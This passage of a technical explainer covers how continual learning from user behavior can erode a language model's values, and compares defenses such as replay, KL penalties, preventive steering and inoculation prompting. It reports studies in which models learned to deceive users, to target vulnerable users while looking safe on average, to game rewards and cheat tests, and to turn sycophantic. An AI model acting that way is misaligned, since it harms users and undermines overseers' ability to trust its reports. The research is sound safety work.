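where d is the distance between their centers. A night of training that moves the center by 0.1 costs 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats, which most tests would miss. If 100 nights all push in the same direction, the center moves by 10 and the divergence from the original model is 50 nats. The two curves then hardly overlap. But if each night pushes in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel out. The average squared distance after 100 nights is 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the average divergence is only 0.5 nats.

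Real training would probably combine the two. If each night's shift has an average of m and a random part with standard deviation s, the expected divergence after n nights is

(n²m² + ns²) / 2

If s is 0.1 and m is only 0.01, the steady part and the random part each contribute 0.5 nats after 100 nights. After 1,000 nights, the steady part contributes 50 nats and the random part 5. A bias that is hard to see in any single update can therefore account for most of the long-run change. A developer who compared each version only with the one before it would find about 0.005 nats every time, so the choice of reference version matters.

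Human habits are systematic, so successive updates tend to push a model in the same direction. Users skip privacy policies almost every time, for example, so each new log would move a model that predicts they will read the policies closer to predicting that they won't. If the habits stay stable, the drift is limited, because once the model's predictions match the frequencies in the log, more records of the same behavior don't move it any further on average. In the earlier privacy example, the trained model ended up 4.40 nats from the original, and the distance would be the same whether it got there in ten nights or a thousand.

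Reaching 50 nats requires a target that keeps moving, and people who respond to the model can move it. Suppose users open the policy half as often as the assistant recommends it, and training on their clicks shifts the assistant's recommendation rate to match. The assistant starts by recommending the policy 80% of the time, so users open it 40% of the time. If the developer trained on that log alone, the recommendation rate would settle at 40%. But if each new log reflects the latest advice, the rate falls to 40%, then 20%, then 10%, and is below 0.1% after ten rounds. This can happen even if nobody comes to care less about privacy. The loop depends on click data changing what the model recommends, so labelling the records as predictions might break it.

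Some evidence suggests that small losses accumulate in practice. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models trained on data they had generated themselves all became less safe, and that safety kept declining as training continued. This evidence is indirect because the training involved no human actions. But it shows that a model can slowly become less safe even when it is trained on its own outputs, which usually limits forgetting.

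### Data that nobody curated

The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes what developers give up when a model learns during use. In post-training, developers can remove tasks that reward cheating and mix in enough examples of good conduct to keep the model's character stable. Learning during use is in effect another round of post-training, but it trains the model to do well at whatever job it has, which is likely to make it more like the kind of agent that succeeds at that job.

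The essay compares the effect of small updates on a model to the effect of work on people. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others. Its example from AI research is a model trained to help a simulated student with homework. Developers can't easily predict how what a model learns in one job will affect its behavior elsewhere, since emergent misalignment has many unexpected triggers. Someone trying to corrupt the model could also feed it bad examples one at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole bad dataset.

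Bounded updates keep the model near the version the developer tested, while unbounded updates can move it any distance away. According to the essay, unbounded updates are much more dangerous, especially if nobody can read what the model has learned. The essay predicts that companies will avoid releasing such models to the public, although open-source developers or competition might change that.

These are analogies and forecasts, and the comparison with human jobs can also suggest the opposite, because nurses and accountants learn professional standards at work along with bad habits. The essay expresses cautious optimism about character training, which is post-training aimed at the assistant's personality and values. It suggests giving a model a little of this training before each daily release. Continual learning could also let developers correct bad behavior soon after they see it.

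Showing users the privacy assistant's forecasts can change what training rewards. If users don't see the forecasts, the assistant can succeed only by predicting well. If it displays "you will probably dismiss this" and users go along with it, the forecast helps cause the dismissal, and training rewards the assistant for influencing people.

### The dilution argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a stronger claim, that enough learning of a certain kind would wash out whatever good character a model had gained from human text. His argument has four premises:

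1. Open-ended learning, in which an AI invents one new field after another without human help, requires continual changes to the weights.
2. As these changes continue, the new data come to make up almost all of what the model has trained on.
3. People have written nothing about fields that don't exist yet, so the model needs some other standard of success, and that standard works as an objective.
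4. The more the model learns from this objective, the more the niceness it got from pretraining gives way to ruthless pursuit of the objective.

Byrnes supports the first premise with a thought experiment. A long line of capable adults from a century before linear algebra existed must invent the whole subject, each working for one hour and leaving notes for the next. Byrnes thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because a person needs much longer than an hour to absorb the concepts well enough to build on them. A model that relied on notes instead of new weights would have the same problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* endorses this premise for the hardest research tasks, but suggests that readable, bounded updates may be enough for most jobs. Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way at all, so his conclusion is conditional.

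The second premise could take a long time to come true. If a model learned from 10 trillion tokens in pretraining and then trained on 10 billion a day, there would be as much new data as old after about three years, and the new data would make up 90% of the total after about 25. But as the charter experiment showed, the amount of data is a poor guide to its effect on any one disposition. A disposition could disappear long before the pretraining text became a small share of the training data, or survive long afterwards if the new data had nothing to do with it.

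Another researcher replied to Byrnes that developers could continue or even increase character training, so that it never became a negligible share of the data. Byrnes answered that character training works only while a model stays close to its pretraining. Training a model to describe itself as honest makes it more honest because, in human writing, honest conduct tends to follow such descriptions. If everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had then lied, the same training would produce a liar. As the weights drift further from pretraining, there is therefore less reason to expect character training to work.

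Developers could instead have a separate model with fixed weights judge the assistant's conduct. Byrnes thinks this would fail too, because strong training against the judge would teach the assistant to fool it, and weak training would eventually fail to correct the assistant's conduct.

The same critic argued that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values, and that an AI might do the same. It could choose goals that fit its values and notice when pursuing them led to results it didn't want. Byrnes replies that people keep beliefs and desires separate in a way that language models don't. Learning to predict the world improves someone's beliefs, but it doesn't tell them what to do in a situation nobody has faced before.

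Both sides are reasoning about systems that don't exist, and no experiment has tested the argument as a whole. The argument also applies only partly to an assistant that imitates people. Such an assistant updates its weights every night by design, so the argument doesn't need its first premise here, and the second could hold if the training lasted long enough. But the assistant's standard of success is human behavior, not an objective to maximise. If training gradually erased the niceness learned in pretraining, the assistant would instead behave like the people in the log, who are rarely ruthless.

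Byrnes's point about honesty may matter more here than his conclusion, because the gap between what people endorse and what they do is a mild version of his world of liars. If records showed people praising privacy and then ignoring it, a model might learn that professing a value is a poor predictor of acting on it. Training the model to profess good values would then do less to improve its conduct. The risk would be greater with records that combine messages and actions, since most click logs don't include statements about values.

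### Competing for an audience

Optimising for reactions comes closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because there is always a higher score to reach. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models with about 8 billion weights each to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Another language model then played 20 people, who commented on the messages and chose between them.

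The main method trained each model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often the trained model beat its original version (50% is a tie) and how often a judge model found false or misleading claims in each version's messages.

| Task and model | Wins against original | False claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
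| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The judge also looked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts, and both increased. Harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, including those for a simpler method that only imitated the winning message. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

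Some of the false claims were small. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, but the trained model wrote 80 in its post. In a sales pitch, a model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger than they are. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the second is a relative increase from a very low rate. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The increase in its false social media posts, from about 17 to 49, is unlikely to be chance. The pattern across all the comparisons is more convincing than most of the individual results.

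El and Zou also tested whether success with simulated customers carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's 56.2% of the time. So the trained model had become more persuasive, but the test doesn't show that falsehoods were the reason.

Each model in this study was trained only once, so the results don't show what happens over many rounds. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* repeatedly trained a Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collecting new ratings for each version. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, and a therapy chatbot was encouraging users to take drugs or steal if they seemed to want that.

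Harmful behavior appeared even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and gave the others proper advice, so its average behavior across all users would have looked safe. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior. Continued character training meant to protect an assistant might similarly improve its scores on the developer's tests without changing its behavior much.

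In another scenario, users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users took the risk. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how a model can raise its ratings by changing what users do.

### Learning from real conversations

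Newer methods learn from what users write after an answer, which says more than a rating does. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model look at its answer twice, once as usual and once after reading the user's next message. For each word, they calculate

A = log [p(word | conversation, next message) / p(word | conversation)]

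Training makes a word more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the assistant recommends reading a privacy notice, and the user replies, "Just tell me where to click." If adding this reply to the model's context lowers the probability of the recommendation from 0.8 to 0.2, A is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and training makes the advice less likely next time. If the user's reply is about something else, A is close to zero and the model hardly changes.

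Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations between people and older chatbots. The table gives percentage scores for the smallest, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, and for a version that simply imitated the older chatbots' answers.

| Training | Answers preferred by a judge | Instructions followed | Hard programming and mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
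| None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Learning from users' replies | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Imitating the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

Learning from users' replies had few side effects, and a larger Qwen model improved on every test. When the researchers used randomly chosen conversations instead of ones with clear feedback, that model's score on hard problems fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4. Imitating older chatbots' answers did much more damage, partly because those answers were often worse than the model's own.

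The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model's answers soon changed to match. The model also kept earlier preferences when three compatible ones were introduced one after another.

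This flexibility is useful for adapting writing style, but it is worrying when a model gives moral advice. The researchers acknowledge that users might reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behavior. They tested writing, instruction following, programming and knowledge, so their results don't show whether the models' honesty or moral judgments changed.

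In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a personal assistant while people use it, updating the weights after every 16 recorded responses. In the paper's homework example, a simulated student wanted mathematics homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, and complained about bold text and numbered lists. When the system learned from the student, a teaching assistant and a teacher together, its first answers reliably suited the student after an average of 11.6 sessions. The researchers measured how fast the model adapted but didn't test whether it became more willing to help with cheating in general. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trained models on a fixed set of real conversations, predicts major gains from training on such conversations continuously and lists safer reward models as future work.

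One precaution is to sort feedback before learning from it. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) separate corrections that any good answer would need from preferences that apply only in some situations, and discard comments that give no clear direction. Only the corrections change the model's default behavior. In real conversations, they made up less than a fifth of the feedback. A user's complaint about privacy advice would probably count as a preference, so it shouldn't change the advice everyone else gets.

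Li and colleagues also found that real users gave fully usable feedback on only 50% of tasks, compared with 97% for simulated users. Experiments with simulated users may therefore exaggerate how quickly a deployed model would improve or get worse. The researchers checked for side effects with a knowledge test, and scores hardly changed.

### Systems that already learn from use

The closest thing to the privacy assistant in commercial use may be Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next action and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that it handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In a simplified version of the reward, the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when they reject it, and gets nothing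 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted 28% more of those it made. Together, these figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing fewer bad ones. But acceptance is a reaction to what the model displays, so a high rate could partly reflect programmers going along with its suggestions.

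Composer, Cursor's larger model, has found ways to exploit its reward. It learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The training system discarded examples with broken commands, so the model avoided the penalty for failing. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. They argue that such exploits are harder with real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done notice when the model doesn't help.

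That protection works only when users object to the change. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One of them was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

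OpenAI could roll back a single large update once the problem became obvious. An assistant that became slightly more agreeable every night might never prompt a rollback. Users who find privacy advice tiresome would have no reason to complain as it disappeared, and might even be more satisfied.

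## Replaying earlier text and penalising distance from the original model

In the one-weight example, the assistant's advice declined because nothing in the loss depended on it. Developers can make the loss depend on it by using replay or a distance penalty. Replay mixes earlier text into the new data, so the model keeps training on what it learned before. A distance penalty raises the loss as the model moves away from the original.

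### How much text to replay

Suppose a fraction p of each night's training examples is earlier text and the rest is the click log. If a single weight w controls both the assistant's advice and its forecast of clicks, the combined loss is

p·½(w − 1)² + (1 − p)·½w²

which is lowest at w = p. With 1% replay, the advice ends up at 0.01, almost entirely on the side of dismissing the notice. With 25% replay, it ends up at 0.25. When the text and the log conflict, replay gives only a compromise, and a small share gives a poor one.

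The result is different in the two-weight example, where the advice is w and the forecast is w + v, because setting w = 1 and v = −1 meets both targets whatever the share of replay. Even a small share eventually restores the advice, but slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and 1% replay, the advice first falls from 1 to about 0.51, then takes about 1,400 more steps to recover half of that loss. With 25% replay, it falls only to about 0.62 and recovers half the loss in about 65 steps.

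Experiments with real text suggest that conflict is often limited. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tunes, varying the size of the model, the kind and amount of new text, and the share of pretraining text mixed in. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text. Replaying 1% prevented most of it and barely affected how well the models learned the new material. The results fit the formula

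rise in loss = A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants for each kind of text. Replay thus limits forgetting as much as making the model 1 + B·p times larger would. For a collection of emails, B is 1,560, so 1% replay is equivalent to a model 16.6 times the size and cuts the first term by about 73%. The cut is about 51% for Wikipedia and 96% for mathematics problems.

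The formula also implies that the share of replayed text must grow with the amount of new data. If the email collection were 100 times as large, keeping forgetting at the same level would take about 7% replay instead of 1%. That is slightly above the largest share tested, 5%, and the models in the experiments had at most 1.3 billion weights.

Larger replay shares make sense when the new dataset is close to the pretraining dataset in size. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens of English and then on equal amounts of other languages, one after another. It found that 25% replay was a better use of computing power than a larger model, but that raising replay to 50% was not. A nightly click log would at first be closer in size to the email collection, but after years of use it could become closer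 to one of these language datasets.

The share of replayed text also depends on whether one counts all the input or only the tokens the model learns to predict. In *Forget About It* (2025), mathematics made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the input during training on legal questions. Because the legal answers were short and only answers counted towards the loss, mathematics supplied about 11%, 38% and 56% of the predicted tokens. Click logs have a similar imbalance, since a long description of a screen may lead to a single recorded action. A developer who replays 1% by length may therefore be giving earlier text much more than 1% of the influence.

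Replay can help a model learn a new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on records of people navigating websites. Mixing in ordinary instruction-following conversations raised the model's accuracy on the web task by up to 4.5%, perhaps because it reduced overfitting to a small set of records. This is one of the few replay experiments with human actions in the training data, but Kotha and Liang didn't measure anything moral.

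In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the share of earlier text depend on what the model is forgetting, instead of fixing it in advance. Before each training step, they score twice as many examples as the step needs. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a copy of the model already trained on the new data, which estimates how much is left to learn. An earlier example's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures forgetting. The step then uses the highest-scoring examples of either kind. For example, if the loss on an earlier paragraph about leases had risen from 0.9 to 1.3 nats, the paragraph would score 0.4, while an earlier recipe that the model predicted as well as before would score 0.

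A Nemotron model trained on legal text with this method learned as much as it did with a fixed 10% replay share and forgot 43% less. On German text, the replay share was 24%, and most of the replayed text covered the subjects the model would otherwise have forgotten most. A developer could use the method to protect a model's moral advice if the pool of earlier examples included moral advice.

No share of replayed text is enough if the model has no room for both kinds of material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish alone. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English. One pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight was close to capacity, and any improvement in Spanish made its English worse. So text and behavior can compete for capacity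 even where they don't contradict each other, especially in small models with very long pretraining.

### Which text to replay

Pretraining text includes moral arguments, murderers' confessions and scripts for swindlers. Replaying a random sample of it keeps a model good at predicting all of these. That should protect the model's moral knowledge, but it may do little to protect the behavior an assistant learned in post-training, because pretraining text contains few examples of that behavior. Protecting it would require replaying post-training conversations as well.

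Small amounts of carefully chosen text can have a large effect. Tice and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned choices in a base model with documents that made up less than a thousandth of its training data. In *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) built a dataset that could supply moral examples to mix into training data. They combined three collections of human moral judgments and turned them into instructions and answers. Models trained on a mix of this dataset and general instruction data kept their performance on general tasks.

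The collections used different moral theories, so Zeng and Mai trained a small classifier to fill in the missing labels. Some of the judgments therefore come from the classifier rather than from people. Zeng and Mai also didn't follow the moral training with behavioral data. Their study shows that a developer can include moral examples with little loss of general ability, but not how long the effect of those examples would last.

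Good examples may also confine bad behavior to certain contexts instead of preventing it. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

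Adding more good examples did little to remove this kind of hidden behavior in the insecure-code experiment described earlier. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers to code-like prompts only from 25.0% to 22.3%. Replaying polite conversations alongside a click log could similarly produce an assistant that is careful in conversation but not when a request looks like a log. Some of the replayed examples should therefore use the log's format, such as a record in which the assistant must decide for itself whether to open a policy.

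### Penalising changes in the model's answers

The most common distance penalty adds the KL divergence to the loss:

L = L_new + λ·KL(new model, original model)

L_new is the loss on the new data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the developer computes the penalty on the click log itself, measuring the divergence from the original model to the new one. If a fraction f of users dismiss the notice and the original model gave dismissal a probability of p₀, the best probability for the new model is

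q = (f + λ·p₀) / (1 + λ)

In the privacy example, f is 0.9978 and p₀ is 0.2. The result is about 0.93 with λ at 0.1, 0.60 with λ at 1, and 0.27 with λ at 10. The penalty works like replay in that training without it would give the same results if the original model had written λ/(1 + λ) of the entries in the log.

But this penalty applies to the forecast, not the advice. In the two-weight example, it depends only on w + v, so it is the same for w = 1, v = 0 as for w = 0, v = 1, even though the second pair reverses the assistant's advice. With λ at 1, training from the original weights stops when the forecast reaches 0.5 and the advice has fallen to 0.75, so the penalty protects the advice only by keeping the forecast from improving further.

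A penalty on requests for advice works much better here because it depends only on w. Training can then reach w = 1 and v = −1, which leaves the advice unchanged and makes the forecast accurate. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that low divergence on the old task, not the new one, limits the damage. To protect answers to moral questions, developers therefore need to include moral questions when they compute the penalty.

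Marek and colleagues found that a KL penalty on earlier text also works better than training on that text again. They fine-tuned a small Llama assistant to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They didn't have Llama's pretraining data, so they used text from another developer's dataset or had the assistant generate some. Given only the marker that starts a document, it produced plausible pretraining text, such as an essay on the origins of Cinderella.

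A KL penalty on either kind of text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Ordinary replay of the other developer's text made forgetting worse, possibly because the model had to learn to predict unfamiliar material. The penalty avoids this because it only penalises changes in the model's predictions. But documents generated this way contain few requests for advice, so protecting an assistant's advice would require conversations too.

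### Penalising changes in weights and internal activity

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed another kind of penalty in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Their method, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most to earlier tasks:

L = L_new + (λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value in the original model, and Fᵢ is its importance. Researchers estimate Fᵢ by running the original model on the earlier tasks, calculating how fast the log-probability of its answers changes with each weight, and averaging the squares of these rates. The more a weight affects those answers, the larger its Fᵢ and the more strongly the penalty keeps it near its original value.

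In the two-weight example, the advice depends only on w. If w has an importance of 1 and v has an importance of 0, only v has changed by the end of training, and both the advice and the forecast are correct. If a single weight controls both, it settles at λ/(1 + λ), which is another compromise.

Once developers have the importance values, they no longer need the earlier text. But the values depend on the questions used to estimate them. If those questions cover only arithmetic and general knowledge, a weight that matters mainly for moral advice could be left almost unprotected. The estimates also describe the model near its original weights, so they become less reliable as fine-tuning moves the weights further away.

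LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues described in 2024, penalises changes in a model's internal activity:

L = L_new + λ·‖x − x₀‖²

Here x is a list of activity values from the model being trained, and x₀ is the corresponding list from the original model on the same text. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. In principle, this distance could reveal a change in how the model represents a situation before its answers change. But like a KL penalty on the log, a penalty based only on activity during click prediction doesn't measure what happens when someone asks for advice.

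### Fixed and moving references

With nightly training, a developer has to choose whether to measure distance from the original model or from the previous night's version. Suppose a single weight starts at 1 and each night's log pulls it towards 0. Each night, training minimises

½w² + ½λ(w − r)²

where r is the reference value and λ is 9. The best value of w is then 0.9r. If r stays at 1, w never falls below 0.9. If r is always the previous night's value, w falls by a tenth every night.

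| Nights of training | w with a fixed reference | w with a nightly reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

A moving reference limits the speed of drift but not its total size. Comparing each version only with the one before it has the same problem. Thede and colleagues measure forgetting against the original model throughout training. Marek and colleagues used a moving reference when they taught a tiny model four tasks in a row, including addition and sorting digits. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the current model and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. The model forgot nothing, but only because each copy still did the earlier tasks well. If a copy of an advice-giving model had started to give worse advice, its examples would teach that advice to the next version.

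A fixed reference, by contrast, resists good changes as well as bad ones. One compromise is to replace the reference only occasionally, after comparing a new version with the original on moral questions and conduct. The developer could then keep deliberate improvements without automatically accepting each night's drift, though the comparison can still miss a masked or conditional change.

### Five defenses against emergent misalignment

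Most of the experiments above measured how well models predicted text or answered factual questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether similar methods prevent broad bad behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Language models wrote these examples, so the study provides only indirect evidence about fine-tuning on human behavior.

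The researchers compared five ways of changing the training:

- A KL penalty on the fine-tuning data.
- LDIFS, using the activity of every fifth layer.
- Preventive steering, which adds a pattern for an evil character to the model's activity during training and removes it afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant and leaves this instruction out afterwards.
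- Interleaving, which mixes in harmless conversations, in most tests equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Temporarily encouraging bad behavior during training can prevent it later, because the encouragement shrinks the gradient. In the two-choice example used earlier, if a harmful answer has a probability of 0.2, the gradient on its score is −0.8. If steering or a prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to −0.1, so training pushes the weights less toward the harmful answer.

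For preventive steering, the researchers recorded a model's average activity while it answered questions as an evil assistant and again as a helpful one. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the evil pattern, e. During training, they replaced the activity h at one layer with h + α·e, where α sets the strength.

They also tried choosing the interleaved conversations instead of picking them at random. For each one, they compared the original model's average loss per token with that of models they had deliberately made misaligned on other datasets:

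s = (L_misaligned − L_original) / (L_original + ε)

The small constant ε prevents very low losses from dominating the ranking. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a high score means that the conversation has much higher perplexity under misaligned models. Losses of 1.2 and 0.5, for example, give a score of about 1.4. Many of the highest-scoring conversations were refusals. The researchers removed them because these refusals made models answer ordinary questions incoherently.

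The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, averaged across the four harmful datasets. The last column measures how well the model learned what it was trained on, so a high number means the defense didn't interfere with that learning.

| Defense | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Harmful in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
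| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

LDIFS did almost nothing at any strength the researchers tried. The KL penalty and preventive steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but the models also learned less from the training data. Random interleaving avoided that problem but made the models less coherent on some datasets, and adding more conversations reduced coherence further. Having the original model write new answers to the same prompts reduced the incoherence.

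Kaczér and colleagues judged selected interleaving the best method overall. Its advantage over random interleaving was smaller in a model with 32 billion weights, where 4.5% of answers were misaligned with selected interleaving and 5.2% with random interleaving, compared with 30.3% without a defense. Inoculation prompting also reached 4.5% in the larger model, but interfered more with learning. These figures come from single runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

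### Tasks that contradict the original model

Three harmless tasks tested whether the defenses would block useful learning. In one, the model had to simplify algebraic expressions in which the usual operators had swapped meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, it solved 30% to 38% of these problems. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, while the other methods caused no serious drop in performance.

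The KL penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, which it couldn't do beforehand. It scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. One possible explanation is that Faroese was mostly new to the model, while the swapped operators contradicted something it already predicted with confidence. An assistant that predicts people will read privacy notices, and is then trained on a log of people dismissing them, is closer to the case of the swapped operators. A strong penalty could therefore prevent it from learning to forecast clicks at all.

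The remaining task was school mathematics, which a 3-billion-weight model learned by reinforcement learning. The table shows its accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 90.7% |
| With a KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| With a KL penalty, λ = 1 | 61.3% |
| With preventive steering, α = 1 | 66.0% |
| With preventive steering, α = 5 | 38.3% |
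| With inoculation prompting | 91.0% |
| With 20% interleaving | 93.7% |

Preventive steering failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model has to find good answers itself. Steering it towards an evil character probably left it with few good attempts to learn from. Imitation avoids this problem because the training data supply the correct answer however the model is steered.

A penalty may also have to stay in place permanently. Kaczér and colleagues cite *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), in which Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty could suppress broad misalignment but that a little further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment on one subject, and is more stable. If so, a few nights of unpenalised training on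 bad examples could undo the effect of months of training with the penalty.

### Inoculation when a model can cheat

Inoculation prompting did no harm in the mathematics experiment, but it is riskier when a model can earn rewards by cheating. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inoculation Adapters* that the prompt can make a model explore more bad strategies during reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost 100% of the time during training when the prompt pointed to a loophole in the tests. They almost never cheated after the researchers removed the prompt, but a model that cheats on nearly every attempt gets little practice at solving the problems honestly.

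Results on how well inoculation works are mixed. Riché and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75% to 90% in production training. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that, in reinforcement learning, inoculation only partially protects against the cheating itself. The same paper says that Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

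The wording of the prompt matters. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen base model entirely on programming solutions that cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts tested, the model ended up better than it had been before training. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used a prompt describing cheating as good behavior because it helps the developers find weak tests. The same paper found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not give comparable protection against emergent misalignment.

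For a click log, the natural inoculation prompt would be the label suggested earlier, which marks each record as a prediction of what a particular user will do. It would be safer than a prompt that calls the assistant evil, because the developer wants the model to predict the user's behavior whenever the label is present.

The careless behavior could still appear under similar labels. Dubiński and colleagues retested the security-course version of the insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on it seemed well behaved on standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question came with a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4o models hardly showed this effect. A developer who labels click data should therefore test the assistant with requests that resemble the label, such as "What would I normally do here?"

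Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter that they first train on the unwanted trait, then attach while the model learns its task, and finally discard. This method also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out, and its simplest form left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. But the versions that suppressed the trait most generally kept less of what the model was supposed to learn.

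### Replaying a model's reports about itself

If harmful fine-tuning works partly by changing what kind of agent the model acts as, replaying examples of the model describing itself may help. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned it on unpopular tastes in art and music, which can cause broad misalignment, and mixed in the original model's answers to questions about itself. These answers made up at most a third of the examples.

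The reports reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting or the same share of ordinary harmless conversations did. Combining the reports with inoculation prompting worked best and also reduced misbehavior under similar prompts. The model still learned some unpopular tastes, but fewer than without the reports.

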